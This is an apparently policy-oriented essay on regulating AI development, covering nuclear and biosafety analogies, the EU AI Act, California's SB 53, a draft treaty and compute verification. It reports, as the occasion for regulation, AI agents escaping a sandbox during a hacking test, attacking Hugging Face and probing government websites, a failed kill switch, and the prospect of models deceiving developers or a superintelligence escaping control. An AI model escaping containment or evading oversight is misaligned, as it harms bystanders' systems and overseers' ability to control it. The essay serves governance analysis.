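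The number of tests is a bigger problem for regulating AI than it was for regulating nuclear testing. The United States carried out 1,030 nuclear tests in just under half a century, few enough for a government to consider each one. Anthropic's 2026 review of its hacking tests covered 141,006 runs. A regulator could not approve that many runs one at a time, so it would have to approve the set-up instead, including isolation and monitoring, much as biosafety rules set standards for a laboratory.

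An AI agent may also be harder to contain than fallout or a virus, because the agent can search for a way out, as OpenAI found again in September. Rules would have to change as agents became more capable, because a containment method that worked on last year's models might no longer be adequate.

### When is domestic licensing enough?

A country can manage a hazard through its own licensing system if it would suffer most of the harm itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is mainly true of AI accidents, so they see no straightforward reason to expect countries to compete by lowering safety standards. For accidents, they compare AI to nuclear power and reject the usual comparison with nuclear weapons. There was no arms race in nuclear power, where people near a plant bear much of the risk and the resulting opposition held the industry back in many countries.

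A country's incentive to require a precaution depends on how much of the harm would fall at home. Suppose a precaution costs a country $1 billion a year and removes a 10% yearly chance of an accident that would do $20 billion of damage. The expected saving is $2 billion a year, so the precaution is worthwhile for the world as a whole. If 80% of the damage would fall at home, the country saves $1.6 billion and has good reason to require the precaution. If only 20% would, it saves $400 million, less than the precaution costs, and will probably refuse unless it gets something in return. Other countries could offer to take the same precaution, and a treaty can arrange that exchange.

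The effects of AI accidents during development do not always stay within one country. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss accidents from the careless adoption of AI and explicitly exclude cyberattacks on foreign countries. However, an agent that escapes its sandbox and breaks into other systems is carrying out a cyberattack that nobody ordered. OpenAI's agents have already affected government websites in Australia. But the known damage has been small enough for national regulators and courts to handle, so these incidents hardly justify a full treaty by themselves.

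Countries could also make more modest agreements. Klyman and Piliero cite the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give notice of dangerous naval manoeuvres. Governments could similarly notify one another of dangerous AI incidents or the start of large training runs. Under the Outer Space Treaty, countries are responsible for what their companies do in space, which gives governments a reason to supervise them. A similar rule for AI would make the country that allowed the work bear part of the cost of damage abroad. In the example above, this would make the precaution more attractive even to a country that would suffer little of the damage itself.

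In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, an episode of Panda's podcast, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is both harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. That seems right for the kinds of accidents seen so far. It would be wrong if a single failure could harm everyone, because even a country with the strictest licensing system could not protect its citizens from a disaster that began in a country with laxer rules.

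### Banning superintelligence

Miotti fears such a disaster from superintelligence, which he defines as fully autonomous AI that is vastly more capable than people. He expects it to pursue its own objectives outside human control. Developers train models on huge amounts of data but understand little of what happens inside them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that they understand perhaps 3%. Miotti argues that even if one scientist discovered how to control a superintelligence, another company or country could rush to build one without using that solution.

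He therefore wants the United States to prohibit the development of superintelligence at home and negotiate an international ban. Members of the agreement would verify one another's compliance, and could use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation to deter non-members. The idea has support across American politics. In the autumn of 2025, both Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, called for a prohibition.

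If nobody could control the finished system, no sandbox would be good enough, and rules would have to prevent anyone from building it. Such a ban would go much further than the Partial Test Ban, which left underground testing legal. It would be closer to a ban on mirror bacteria, which many biologists think nobody should create. But the argument depends on a prediction about systems that do not yet exist. The 2026 incidents are only weak evidence for that prediction, since OpenAI began shutting its agents down once the company understood what was happening.

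A ban on superintelligence is also hard to define. Developers can confirm that a system is vastly more capable than people only after they have trained it, and by then they have broken the ban. A workable rule would have to rely on an earlier sign that a developer was getting close, and it would also stop some harmless systems.

Miotti believes that no country has an interest in building a technology that could overpower its own security forces. This is true only if governments share his view that nobody could control it. To explain why neither the United States nor China wants to slow down, Kluth quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins". A government that thinks this way may see a proposed ban as a rival's attempt to hold it back. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, Hatz (2025) reports a similar lesson from the Baruch Plan. The Soviet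 Union saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance, and today's rivals are unlikely to find an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead.

Enforcing a ban could also create new dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that defending against superintelligence would mean concentrating control over AI, while defending against people who abuse AI often means widening access to it. They doubt a compromise would satisfy both aims. Whether a ban is worth the risk depends mostly on how likely an uncontrollable system is, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate that.

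Miotti answers doubts about political feasibility by noting that people also thought nuclear nonproliferation was unrealistic, and that no country has used a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. That record is encouraging, but it mostly concerns use and is little evidence that a ban on development would work. Ten states have built nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled its own.

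### Is the nuclear or the biological model better?

Technology executives often compare AI to nuclear technology. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both cited the IAEA as an example for AI.

Panda and LaRoche think nuclear history is a useful starting point but a poor template. Inspectors can track uranium and plutonium much more easily than the components of AI. States developed nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, while private companies develop most AI, for profit and for use in almost every industry. They add that people exaggerate the success of the nuclear regime. Sweden and Switzerland gave up their weapons programmes because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil gave up theirs after becoming democracies.

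Panda and LaRoche also see no AI equivalent of Hiroshima that might turn fear into political action. They doubt that the 2026 escapes will produce lasting pressure for oversight, because the incidents did no large-scale damage and seem remote from most people's lives. Gibbons quotes their observation that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful and widely usable capability. But she finds the analogy helpful in one respect, because just as an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people.

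These differences are good reasons not to copy the NPT, whose inspectors spend most of their time tracking material. They matter less for the Partial Test Ban, under which governments watch for a dangerous event and do not need to account for any uranium. A government can also require companies on its territory to isolate dangerous tests without tracking every chip or copy of a model. Hatz argues more broadly that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ, because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is informative.

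In *Treat AI Like a Biological Weapon, Not a Nuclear One* (2023), Javorsky prefers the biological model. She works at the Future of Life Institute, which had recently called for a six-month pause in developing more powerful AI. In her account, nuclear power never recovered from being introduced to the public as a bomb, or from the later accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Biotechnology did better, she says, because prohibitions, regulations and professional norms kept it reasonably safe while still allowing scientists to produce COVID-19 vaccines at unprecedented speed. She argues that early restraint protects the public and also protects the industry from a backlash.

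Javorsky gives the BWC too much credit when she says it paused the biological arms race, since the Soviet Union was enlarging its programme as the treaty took effect. The convention would also do nothing about a well-meaning company that lost control of a model. Laboratory safety rules are a better guide because they cover accidents. But in the United States those rules mostly bind institutions that receive federal research money, and AI companies largely pay for their own work. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, while governments built two. A government that wanted similar precautions from AI developers would probably have to pass a law, since it could not simply threaten to withdraw their grants.

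## Which stages do today's AI rules and commitments reach?

Most binding AI rules apply when a company releases a model or puts it to use. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 also cover training and internal use, but mainly by requiring companies to assess and report risks. Neither law requires companies to get a regulator's approval before a training run. When OpenAI stopped some of its training in 2026, it decided for itself what to stop and when to restart.

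### Research exemptions in Europe

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its provisions take effect in phases. Article 2 exempts AI models and systems developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". It separately exempts research, testing or development on a model before the model is on the market or in service. Recital 25 explains that the law should respect freedom of science and support innovation, and confirms that the second exemption also covers research aimed at a product.

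The exemption for science depends on purpose, much like the peaceful justification in the Biological Weapons Convention. The exemption for early work depends on timing, so it applies equally to a company building a commercial chatbot and to a university.

The Act's exemption for early work does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which means deliberate trials outside a laboratory or simulation, such as trying a medical system on patients. The hacking test from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 probably would not count as real-world testing, because OpenAI meant to keep it inside a simulation. This is a weakness in the rule because bystanders need the most protection when containment fails unexpectedly.

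The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It left both research exemptions in place.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exception suits an accidental escape better, because it depends on what a test could do to other people, not on what the developer planned. For example, testing a badly isolated agent could interfere with strangers' right to privacy if the agent downloaded their private files. But the convention binds governments, which have considerable freedom in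 how they apply it to companies, and it has no inspectors to visit laboratories.

### How the AI Act reaches back into training

The EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models partly reverse its exemption for early work, which seems to leave training alone. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do a wide range of tasks. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that such a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses a "systemic risk", if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Systemic risk means possible large-scale harm to public health, safety or society.

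*Article 52* of the EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. According to *Recital 112*, developers plan training and allocate computing well in advance, so they can often give notice early.

Suppose a company has 20,000 chips, each doing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they do 8 × 10^18 operations a second and pass the 10^25 threshold after about two weeks. If the company has reserved the chips for three months, it knows before training begins that it will pass the threshold, so it could tell the Commission about the model then.

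*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires the developer to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks (including those that stem from development), report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attackers. In its guidelines, quoted by PPC Land, the Commission considers a model's life cycle to begin "at the start of the large pre-training run". According to Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the duties then continue through every later phase of development.

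These duties are compatible with the exemption only because they depend on the model eventually reaching the European market. If two companies train identical models, one for release in Europe and the other only for research, the first has to account for the risks of its training run but the second generally does not, even though its model is just as likely to escape. OpenAI never planned to release the research model responsible for most of the July attack, so that model may well have been outside the Act.

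The developer can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, though the duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can designate a model that used less computing as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of the most advanced models.

A voluntary Code of Practice comes closest to a rule for stopping development. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, but Meta refused. Signatories promise to proceed with development only if the systemic risks are acceptable, though each company makes the first judgement about its own risks.

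The Commission gained its full enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. It can now demand information, require companies to reduce risks, order a model's recall and impose fines. For models that were on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply. The guidelines encourage companies to cooperate informally with the Commission's AI Office during training. This is less than a licence, but it lets officials ask questions before the model is finished.

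### Does the AI Act cover internal use?

GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. Whether the EU AI Act applies to such internal use is an open question, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memo from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

Pistillo bases much of the case for coverage on two passages. The Act applies to an AI system that a company supplies "for own use in the Union". Under Recital 97, a company's general-purpose model should count as being on the market once the company builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A coding agent that a company gives to its own engineers in Europe seems to meet both conditions.

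Pistillo argues that a company could not exempt the agent by saying it is doing research, because the Act's scientific exemption covers only models developed and used solely for science, and the Act distinguishes science from research aimed at a product. This argument is convincing for most frontier models, since few companies train one just to do science. He also argues that excluding internal general-purpose models would be odd, because the Act would then regulate a company's weaker internal systems but not its strongest ones.

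Location is a bigger difficulty. An agent deployed in a Paris office is in use in the EU, but most leading American developers do their research in California. The Act also applies to foreign companies when somebody uses a system's output in the EU. A court might have to decide whether that includes code an agent writes in San Francisco for a product later sold in Europe.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as on the market if the developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Other purely internal uses are exempt unless the model has systemic risk, according to the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). These interpretations indicate how the Commission will enforce the law, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

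### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, avoids much of this uncertainty because it explicitly mentions internal use. It covers companies that have used more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model or have started a run meant to exceed that. A run of that size would take nearly five months on the 20,000 chips in the earlier example. The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

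A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. As Pistillo points out, the framework must cover catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of the company's frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these internal risks, normally every three months. By the time it releases a new model, it must publish a report on the model that includes a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk.

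The law therefore covers models that no customer has used, an important advance on rules that apply only from release. But its threshold for harm is high. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if it creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, but as far as anyone knows, the July attack injured nobody. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. It is therefore unclear whether this law would have required OpenAI to report the July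 attack, which suggests that the definition is too narrow for accidents during development.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also relies on published safety plans and incident reports, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither state requires companies to get permission before training a model.

President Biden ordered companies in October 2023 to tell the government about current or planned training runs above 10^26 FLOP, along with their security measures and the results of safety tests. The order only required reporting, but it applied during training, whether or not the company intended to release the model. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

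### Control of chips, and China's rules

American export controls apply even earlier, before a foreign developer can begin training. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. Officials decide which chips need a licence mainly by technical performance, so a Chinese hospital may face the same restriction as a weapons laboratory. After a summit in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

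Nuclear export controls are meant to keep the buyer's work peaceful, while the chip controls are mostly meant to slow a rival. The chip controls can delay a dangerous training run in China, but they don't limit what an American company with plenty of chips can train or test.

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. Developers must use lawful sources of training data, and providers of services able to influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. But the rules exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public. The data rules therefore apply to training when the finished model is intended for the public, much as the AI Act does. Other laws, such as those on cybersecurity, would have to cover a laboratory that loses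 control of a purely internal model.

### Companies that paused their own training

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. This stage of training rewards a model for completing tasks well. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. *Time* reported that OpenAI had also moved resources towards safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*).

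The company gave two reasons: the attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have hacking abilities at the "Critical" level of the company's safety policy. In a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, it said that as models improve, "the risks associated with developing and testing them internally also grow". This is close to the argument for controlling development, and it comes from a company that such control would restrict.

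Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that after the attack, OpenAI suspended work in its research clusters in which advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access. It then let individual projects resume after checking them, but a significant number were still waiting for safer environments in mid-August. Smaller training runs and tests continued during the pause, partly to find out whether the new safeguards worked.

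OpenAI also made some lasting changes. It now monitors all reinforcement learning, and all tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August it decided that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A regulator could plausibly require such monitoring, since OpenAI has shown that a developer can spare the computing.

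Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company paused some frontier AI training because it had committed to step in when a model's abilities began to outpace its ability to keep the model safe. In EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, he also calls for common safety standards across the industry. He has a commercial reason to want them, because a company that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors. PYMNTS described Meta as speeding up while OpenAI slowed down.

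OpenAI paused training again after the escape on 20 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed, while KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to the agents probing government websites.

The August pause shows that a leading developer can interrupt its most valuable work for safety reasons, at considerable cost. It is weaker evidence that voluntary restraint will last, because OpenAI decided which runs to stop, which repairs were sufficient and when to restart, much as the influenza researchers did when they ended their pause in 2013. The September escape came less than a month after the largest run resumed. Outside reviewers might not have prevented it, but they could have tested the repairs and would have had less interest in a quick restart.

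### The US-China dialogue

In late September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, quotes a November speech by Treasury Secretary Bessent about the dialogue's aims. He expected the two governments to exchange best practices "for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* adds that Bessent wanted no illusions about the two countries' differences on AI.

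Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. Such an agreement controls the application of AI rather than its development. According to Rediff, the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported Xi's more general hope that the two countries would keep AI under human control.

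The incident channel would be more useful for accidents during development. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital, a quick warning could help the hospital respond and make Beijing less likely to mistake the intrusion for a state attack. But the American government would first have to know about the escape, and in July even OpenAI was slow to notice. Sharing methods for testing models could also help both countries, but neither has announced a limit on training.

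### Who can enforce these measures

The European Commission has the strongest tools for companies that sell in Europe. It can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. California's attorney general can seek at most $1 million per violation from the same company, far less than delaying a major model would cost. But the attorney general can act when a large developer breaks its own published safety framework, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable once the company includes it in that framework.

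Under OpenAI's policy, nobody outside the company could have ordered it to extend its August pause. The United States and China have announced no penalties for breaking their understandings.

| Stage | Measure | What it requires | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | US chip export controls | A licence to sell advanced chips to China | US government, against sellers |
| Training | EU AI Act, for models headed to the European market | Notice above 10^25 FLOP, risk assessment, security | European Commission, since August 2026 |
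| Training | China's generative AI rules, for public services | Lawful training data | Chinese authorities |
| Training and testing | OpenAI's 2026 pauses | A halt to runs the company selects | None |
| Testing before release | Council of Europe convention | Safeguards if tests could interfere with rights | National governments, under their own laws |
| Internal use | California's SB 53 | Assessment of catastrophic risk, regular summaries to the state | California's attorney general |
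| Internal use | EU AI Act | Possibly the same duties as for released models | European Commission, if the courts accept its reading |
| Release | SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act from January 2027 | Published safety information | State authorities |
| Release | China's generative AI rules | Security assessment and registration for some public services | Chinese authorities |
| Military use | Trump-Xi understanding of November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | None announced |

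## What would a limit on AI development measure, and could it be verified?

A limit on AI development would most likely measure computation, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Governments would then have to find the chips that do the computing and check how their owners use them. They could probably verify a high limit today, since very large data centres are hard to hide. A limit low enough to stop progress towards superintelligence would also require inspectors inside data centres and checks on researchers, and much of the technology needed to verify it is not ready.

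### What a rule could measure

Ideally, a rule would limit dangerous abilities directly. Baker gives the example of stopping a training run once the model's hacking skill reaches a set level on an objective test. A national regulator could use such a rule, but it depends on good tests, and a rival government would have to trust the results. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would also prefer to limit capabilities, but in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* they propose limiting computation because it is relatively easy to define and measure.

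However, the amount of computation a company uses is a poor measure of how carefully it works. Rules meant to prevent accidents like the July attack on Hugging Face should therefore cover isolation and monitoring rather than computation. Limits on computation are meant to slow or stop the growth of AI abilities.

### Chips compared with fissile material

Specialised chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium and plutonium, and they come from only a few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, and Scher and colleagues think only two or three TSMC plants use the process that makes most of them. Two or three companies dominate the high-speed memory the chips need. But China is building its own supply chain, so the supply may not stay this concentrated.

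Chips are easier to count than plutonium but harder to detect. Each chip is a separate object that can carry a serial number, whereas the operator of a reprocessing plant has to measure plutonium as it moves through pipes and tanks. But inspectors can find radioactive particles of uranium or plutonium long after someone has removed the rest of the material, while chips leave no such trace.

Reactors gradually use up their fuel and bombs destroy theirs, but a chip can finish a permitted job and start a forbidden one the same day. An inspector who knows where a chip is must therefore still find out what it is running. Chips do, however, become outdated within a few years, while the plutonium isotope used in bombs has a half-life of about 24,000 years. Halting chip production would therefore shrink the supply of useful chips much faster than halting plutonium production would shrink the supply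 of usable plutonium.

Civil demand for chips is also much wider. The IAEA monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities, while many companies and universities own AI chips, and most of them have no interest in training a frontier model. NIPP, an American national security think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that states can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over its inputs. This is a good objection to counting AI systems, but chips are one of those inputs, and states can count them. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a narrower scheme that would track only the computing each country uses for military AI. That would affect fewer owners but might be harder to check, because a commercial data centre can do military work.

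The most important difference between plutonium and model weights is that a thief can copy weights and leave the original in place, whereas stealing plutonium reduces the plant's stock. Running the copy also takes far fewer chips than training the model did, so chip controls are most useful before training finishes. Scher and colleagues argue that governments have to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards they would also have to control how people run it.

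### A draft treaty to halt AI progress

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose leaders think superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Their draft treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

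The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and several companies have already carried out runs above the proposed limit. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The weights of many older models are already public, so the draft does not restrict their use, but it bans further training of these models above 10^23 FLOP.

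Each country would have 120 days to find every group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025), move the chips to declared sites and submit a register. It would update the register every 90 days, give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and destroy old ones only under supervision. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. Owners could keep their chips and run existing models on them.

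The United States and China would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, which governs the treaty, and each could veto its decisions. The Council would appoint the head of a technical body that coordinates inspections and adjusts the limits. A country could withdraw on a year's notice but would first have to give up or disable its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. This requirement is a response to North Korea, which kept its nuclear plants when it left the NPT. The draft allows cyberattacks and military strikes, as a last resort, on facilities that seem to be developing superintelligence.

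Article VIII of the draft restricts research into methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

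The MIRI draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so a company could not defend a forbidden run by showing that it wanted to cure a disease. This goes much further than the Biological Weapons Convention, whose prohibitions depend on purpose.

### How long a fixed threshold lasts

A modern AI chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, but during training it spends part of its time waiting for data. If it averages 40% of its peak speed, a thousand chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days, and 16 chips would take about five years. Scher and colleagues estimate two years for 16 chips because they assume 50% utilisation and less precise arithmetic, which is faster. On either estimate, breaking the limit with 16 unregistered chips would take years.

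A given level of capability would become easier to reach as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP when a treaty begins would take about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP two years later.

| Years after the limit is set | FLOP needed for the same capability | Chips needed to finish in 29 days | Time on 16 chips |
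|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 1,000 | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 333 | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 111 | 200 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 37 | 67 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 12 | 22 days |

A fixed threshold would therefore permit better models every year. After two years, a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that would have taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the treaty began, more than twice what DeepSeek-R1 used. A little over four years after the treaty began, a developer could use less than 10^22 FLOP to train a model as capable as the limit had originally allowed, and would not have to report the run.

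The MIRI draft's technical body could cut the thresholds by two-thirds every year to compensate. But the limit on unregistered chips would have to fall too, from 16 to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. Eventually the limit would cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try, so they want to restrict research as well.

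The threefold estimate comes from a March 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, and Scher and colleagues were still relying on it in late 2025. It predates reasoning models, which improve their answers by computing for longer before they reply, so the current rate may be quite different. If the requirement only halved each year, the gap between 10^24 and 10^22 would close in about six and a half years. If it fell fivefold each year, the gap would close in less than three. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed 7.2-fold by itself.

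Daley adds that reasoning models can gain new abilities without a new training run. He still thinks monitoring training computation is defensible in the near term, because a large run produces evidence before the model is finished. But he regards training computation as a warning sign, and says governments will have to revise it as the technology changes.

### What each method of checking can show

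An inventory of chips could start with the sales records that companies already keep. Manufacturers know how many chips they have made, and the first buyers are mostly large companies. Such an inventory can show who should have the chips but not what they are computing, and it may miss smuggled or resold chips. No international register exists yet.

Even a very good inventory leaves room for cheating. If a country has five million chips and can account for 99.9% of them, the 5,000 missing chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about six days. Inventories at large plutonium plants have the same problem.

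Satellites and electricity records can reveal large undeclared data centres. Intelligence agencies already use these methods, so this is the most mature form of checking. Scher and colleagues say that a site with 100,000 H100 chips is hard to hide and that agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about a site with 1,000, which would use about as much electricity as a thousand American homes, a normal amount for a factory. They think that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

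Detection from a distance therefore suits a high limit better than MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Someone who hid 10,000 chips for a year could do about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, so satellites would be most useful for enforcing a limit above that. They would give little assurance that developers were keeping to MIRI's limit, which the same chips could reach in three days.

Usage records would help inspectors tell what declared chips are doing. Training usually requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does, so network traffic can help distinguish the two. Inspectors could also limit the connections between chips, or repeat part of a declared job to see whether they get the same result. None of these methods would provide information about chips at a secret site. Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from running a model, because reinforcement learning involves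 running a model many times to produce the answers it learns from.

Ideally, a chip would keep a record of its work that its owner could not alter. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that secure mechanisms of this kind would take two to five years to develop, and they had seen no significant progress by late 2025. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* is more optimistic, arguing that rules on AI development can be verified. It reports that in July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support such tools. Their request shows demand for the tools, but it does not show that the tools can withstand a government determined to defeat them.

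On-site inspectors could check wiring, count chips and question staff. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that a forbidden training run would then be about as hard to hide as a plane taking off in view of an air-traffic controller. That is plausible for declared sites where inspectors work every day. Many industries already accept permanent inspectors, and American nuclear power plants have two each. But no international body has inspectors trained to check AI workloads, and inspectors cannot visit a site they don't know about.

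The MIRI draft allows challenge inspections of suspicious sites, with access within 24 hours and up to 20 a year in any country, but the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft's model, the Chemical Weapons Convention, is stronger here because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

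Whistleblowers might reveal what the other methods miss, including a secret site or a government's intentions. The draft would offer them asylum, protect their families and cancel any confidentiality agreement that barred them from reporting. Suppose that each person in a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. A project with 100 people would have a 63% chance of exposure that year, but one with ten people would have less than a 10% chance. In practice, the chances would not be independent, because fear would affect everyone at once. Biopreparat employed thousands of people, yet the West learned little about it before 1989. Silence from insiders is therefore weak evidence that a country is complying.

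### What inspection gives away

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Daley summarises, argue that this kind of access helps explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough to know its rival is complying, but what it sees may also help it in a later war. The problem is worst when satellites are not enough and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and forbidden work happen side by side. The ABM Treaty avoided this problem by restricting work only from field testing onwards, when satellites could see it.

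Daley applies the argument to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set size and let the other monitor it. The agreement would be meant to give each side warning, so that neither had to assume the worst about the other. It would not limit the size of runs.

To check that China had declared all its large training runs, American monitors would want to know how many chips it had, how they were connected and how busy they were. They might also want to examine the training jobs. From this they could also learn how quickly China could mobilise its computing, where the bottlenecks were and which sites did military work. American companies would expose similar secrets to China. Even a series of brief reports could reveal how often a company trains new models, and a government could store the reports and analyse them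 later with better AI.

China might therefore limit what it disclosed, which would leave the United States less sure that China was complying. American opponents of the agreement could then demand more access, and the fear of spying would grow. Daley thinks better monitoring can make this cycle worse, because the same analysis that detects a hidden training run can also extract more secrets. Governments had a similar argument over nuclear tests. An explosion in a large underground cavity produces a weaker tremor, and opponents of a test ban treated this as a reason to reject the whole treaty, although digging the cavity and hiding the work would have been difficult.

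Cryptography offers a partial solution. Lawfare describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on private data and prove the result is correct without showing the data. A company might use these techniques to prove that a run stayed below the threshold without handing over its code. But the proof would cover only the chips that took part in it, so each side would still have to look for undeclared ones. Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this works across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

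Verification also has to be fast. Daley points out that monitors provide no warning if they detect a run only after somebody has trained and copied the model. The MIRI draft gives a country five days to explain a suspicious activity. A country with 10,000 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in that time, so the Executive Council would have to order an inspection at once.

Even perfect monitoring would not by itself give both countries a reason to sign. If a small lead in AI could become a permanent advantage, the leading country would be worse off if it warned its rival. Daley's agreement is plausible only if both countries expect the race to continue without a decisive winner.

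### Lessons from nuclear verification

Baker is cautiously optimistic that states could manage these problems for AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips. Governments have accepted intrusive checks before. Almost all of them disclose where their nuclear energy plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres would cost at most slightly more than states already accept for nuclear inspections.

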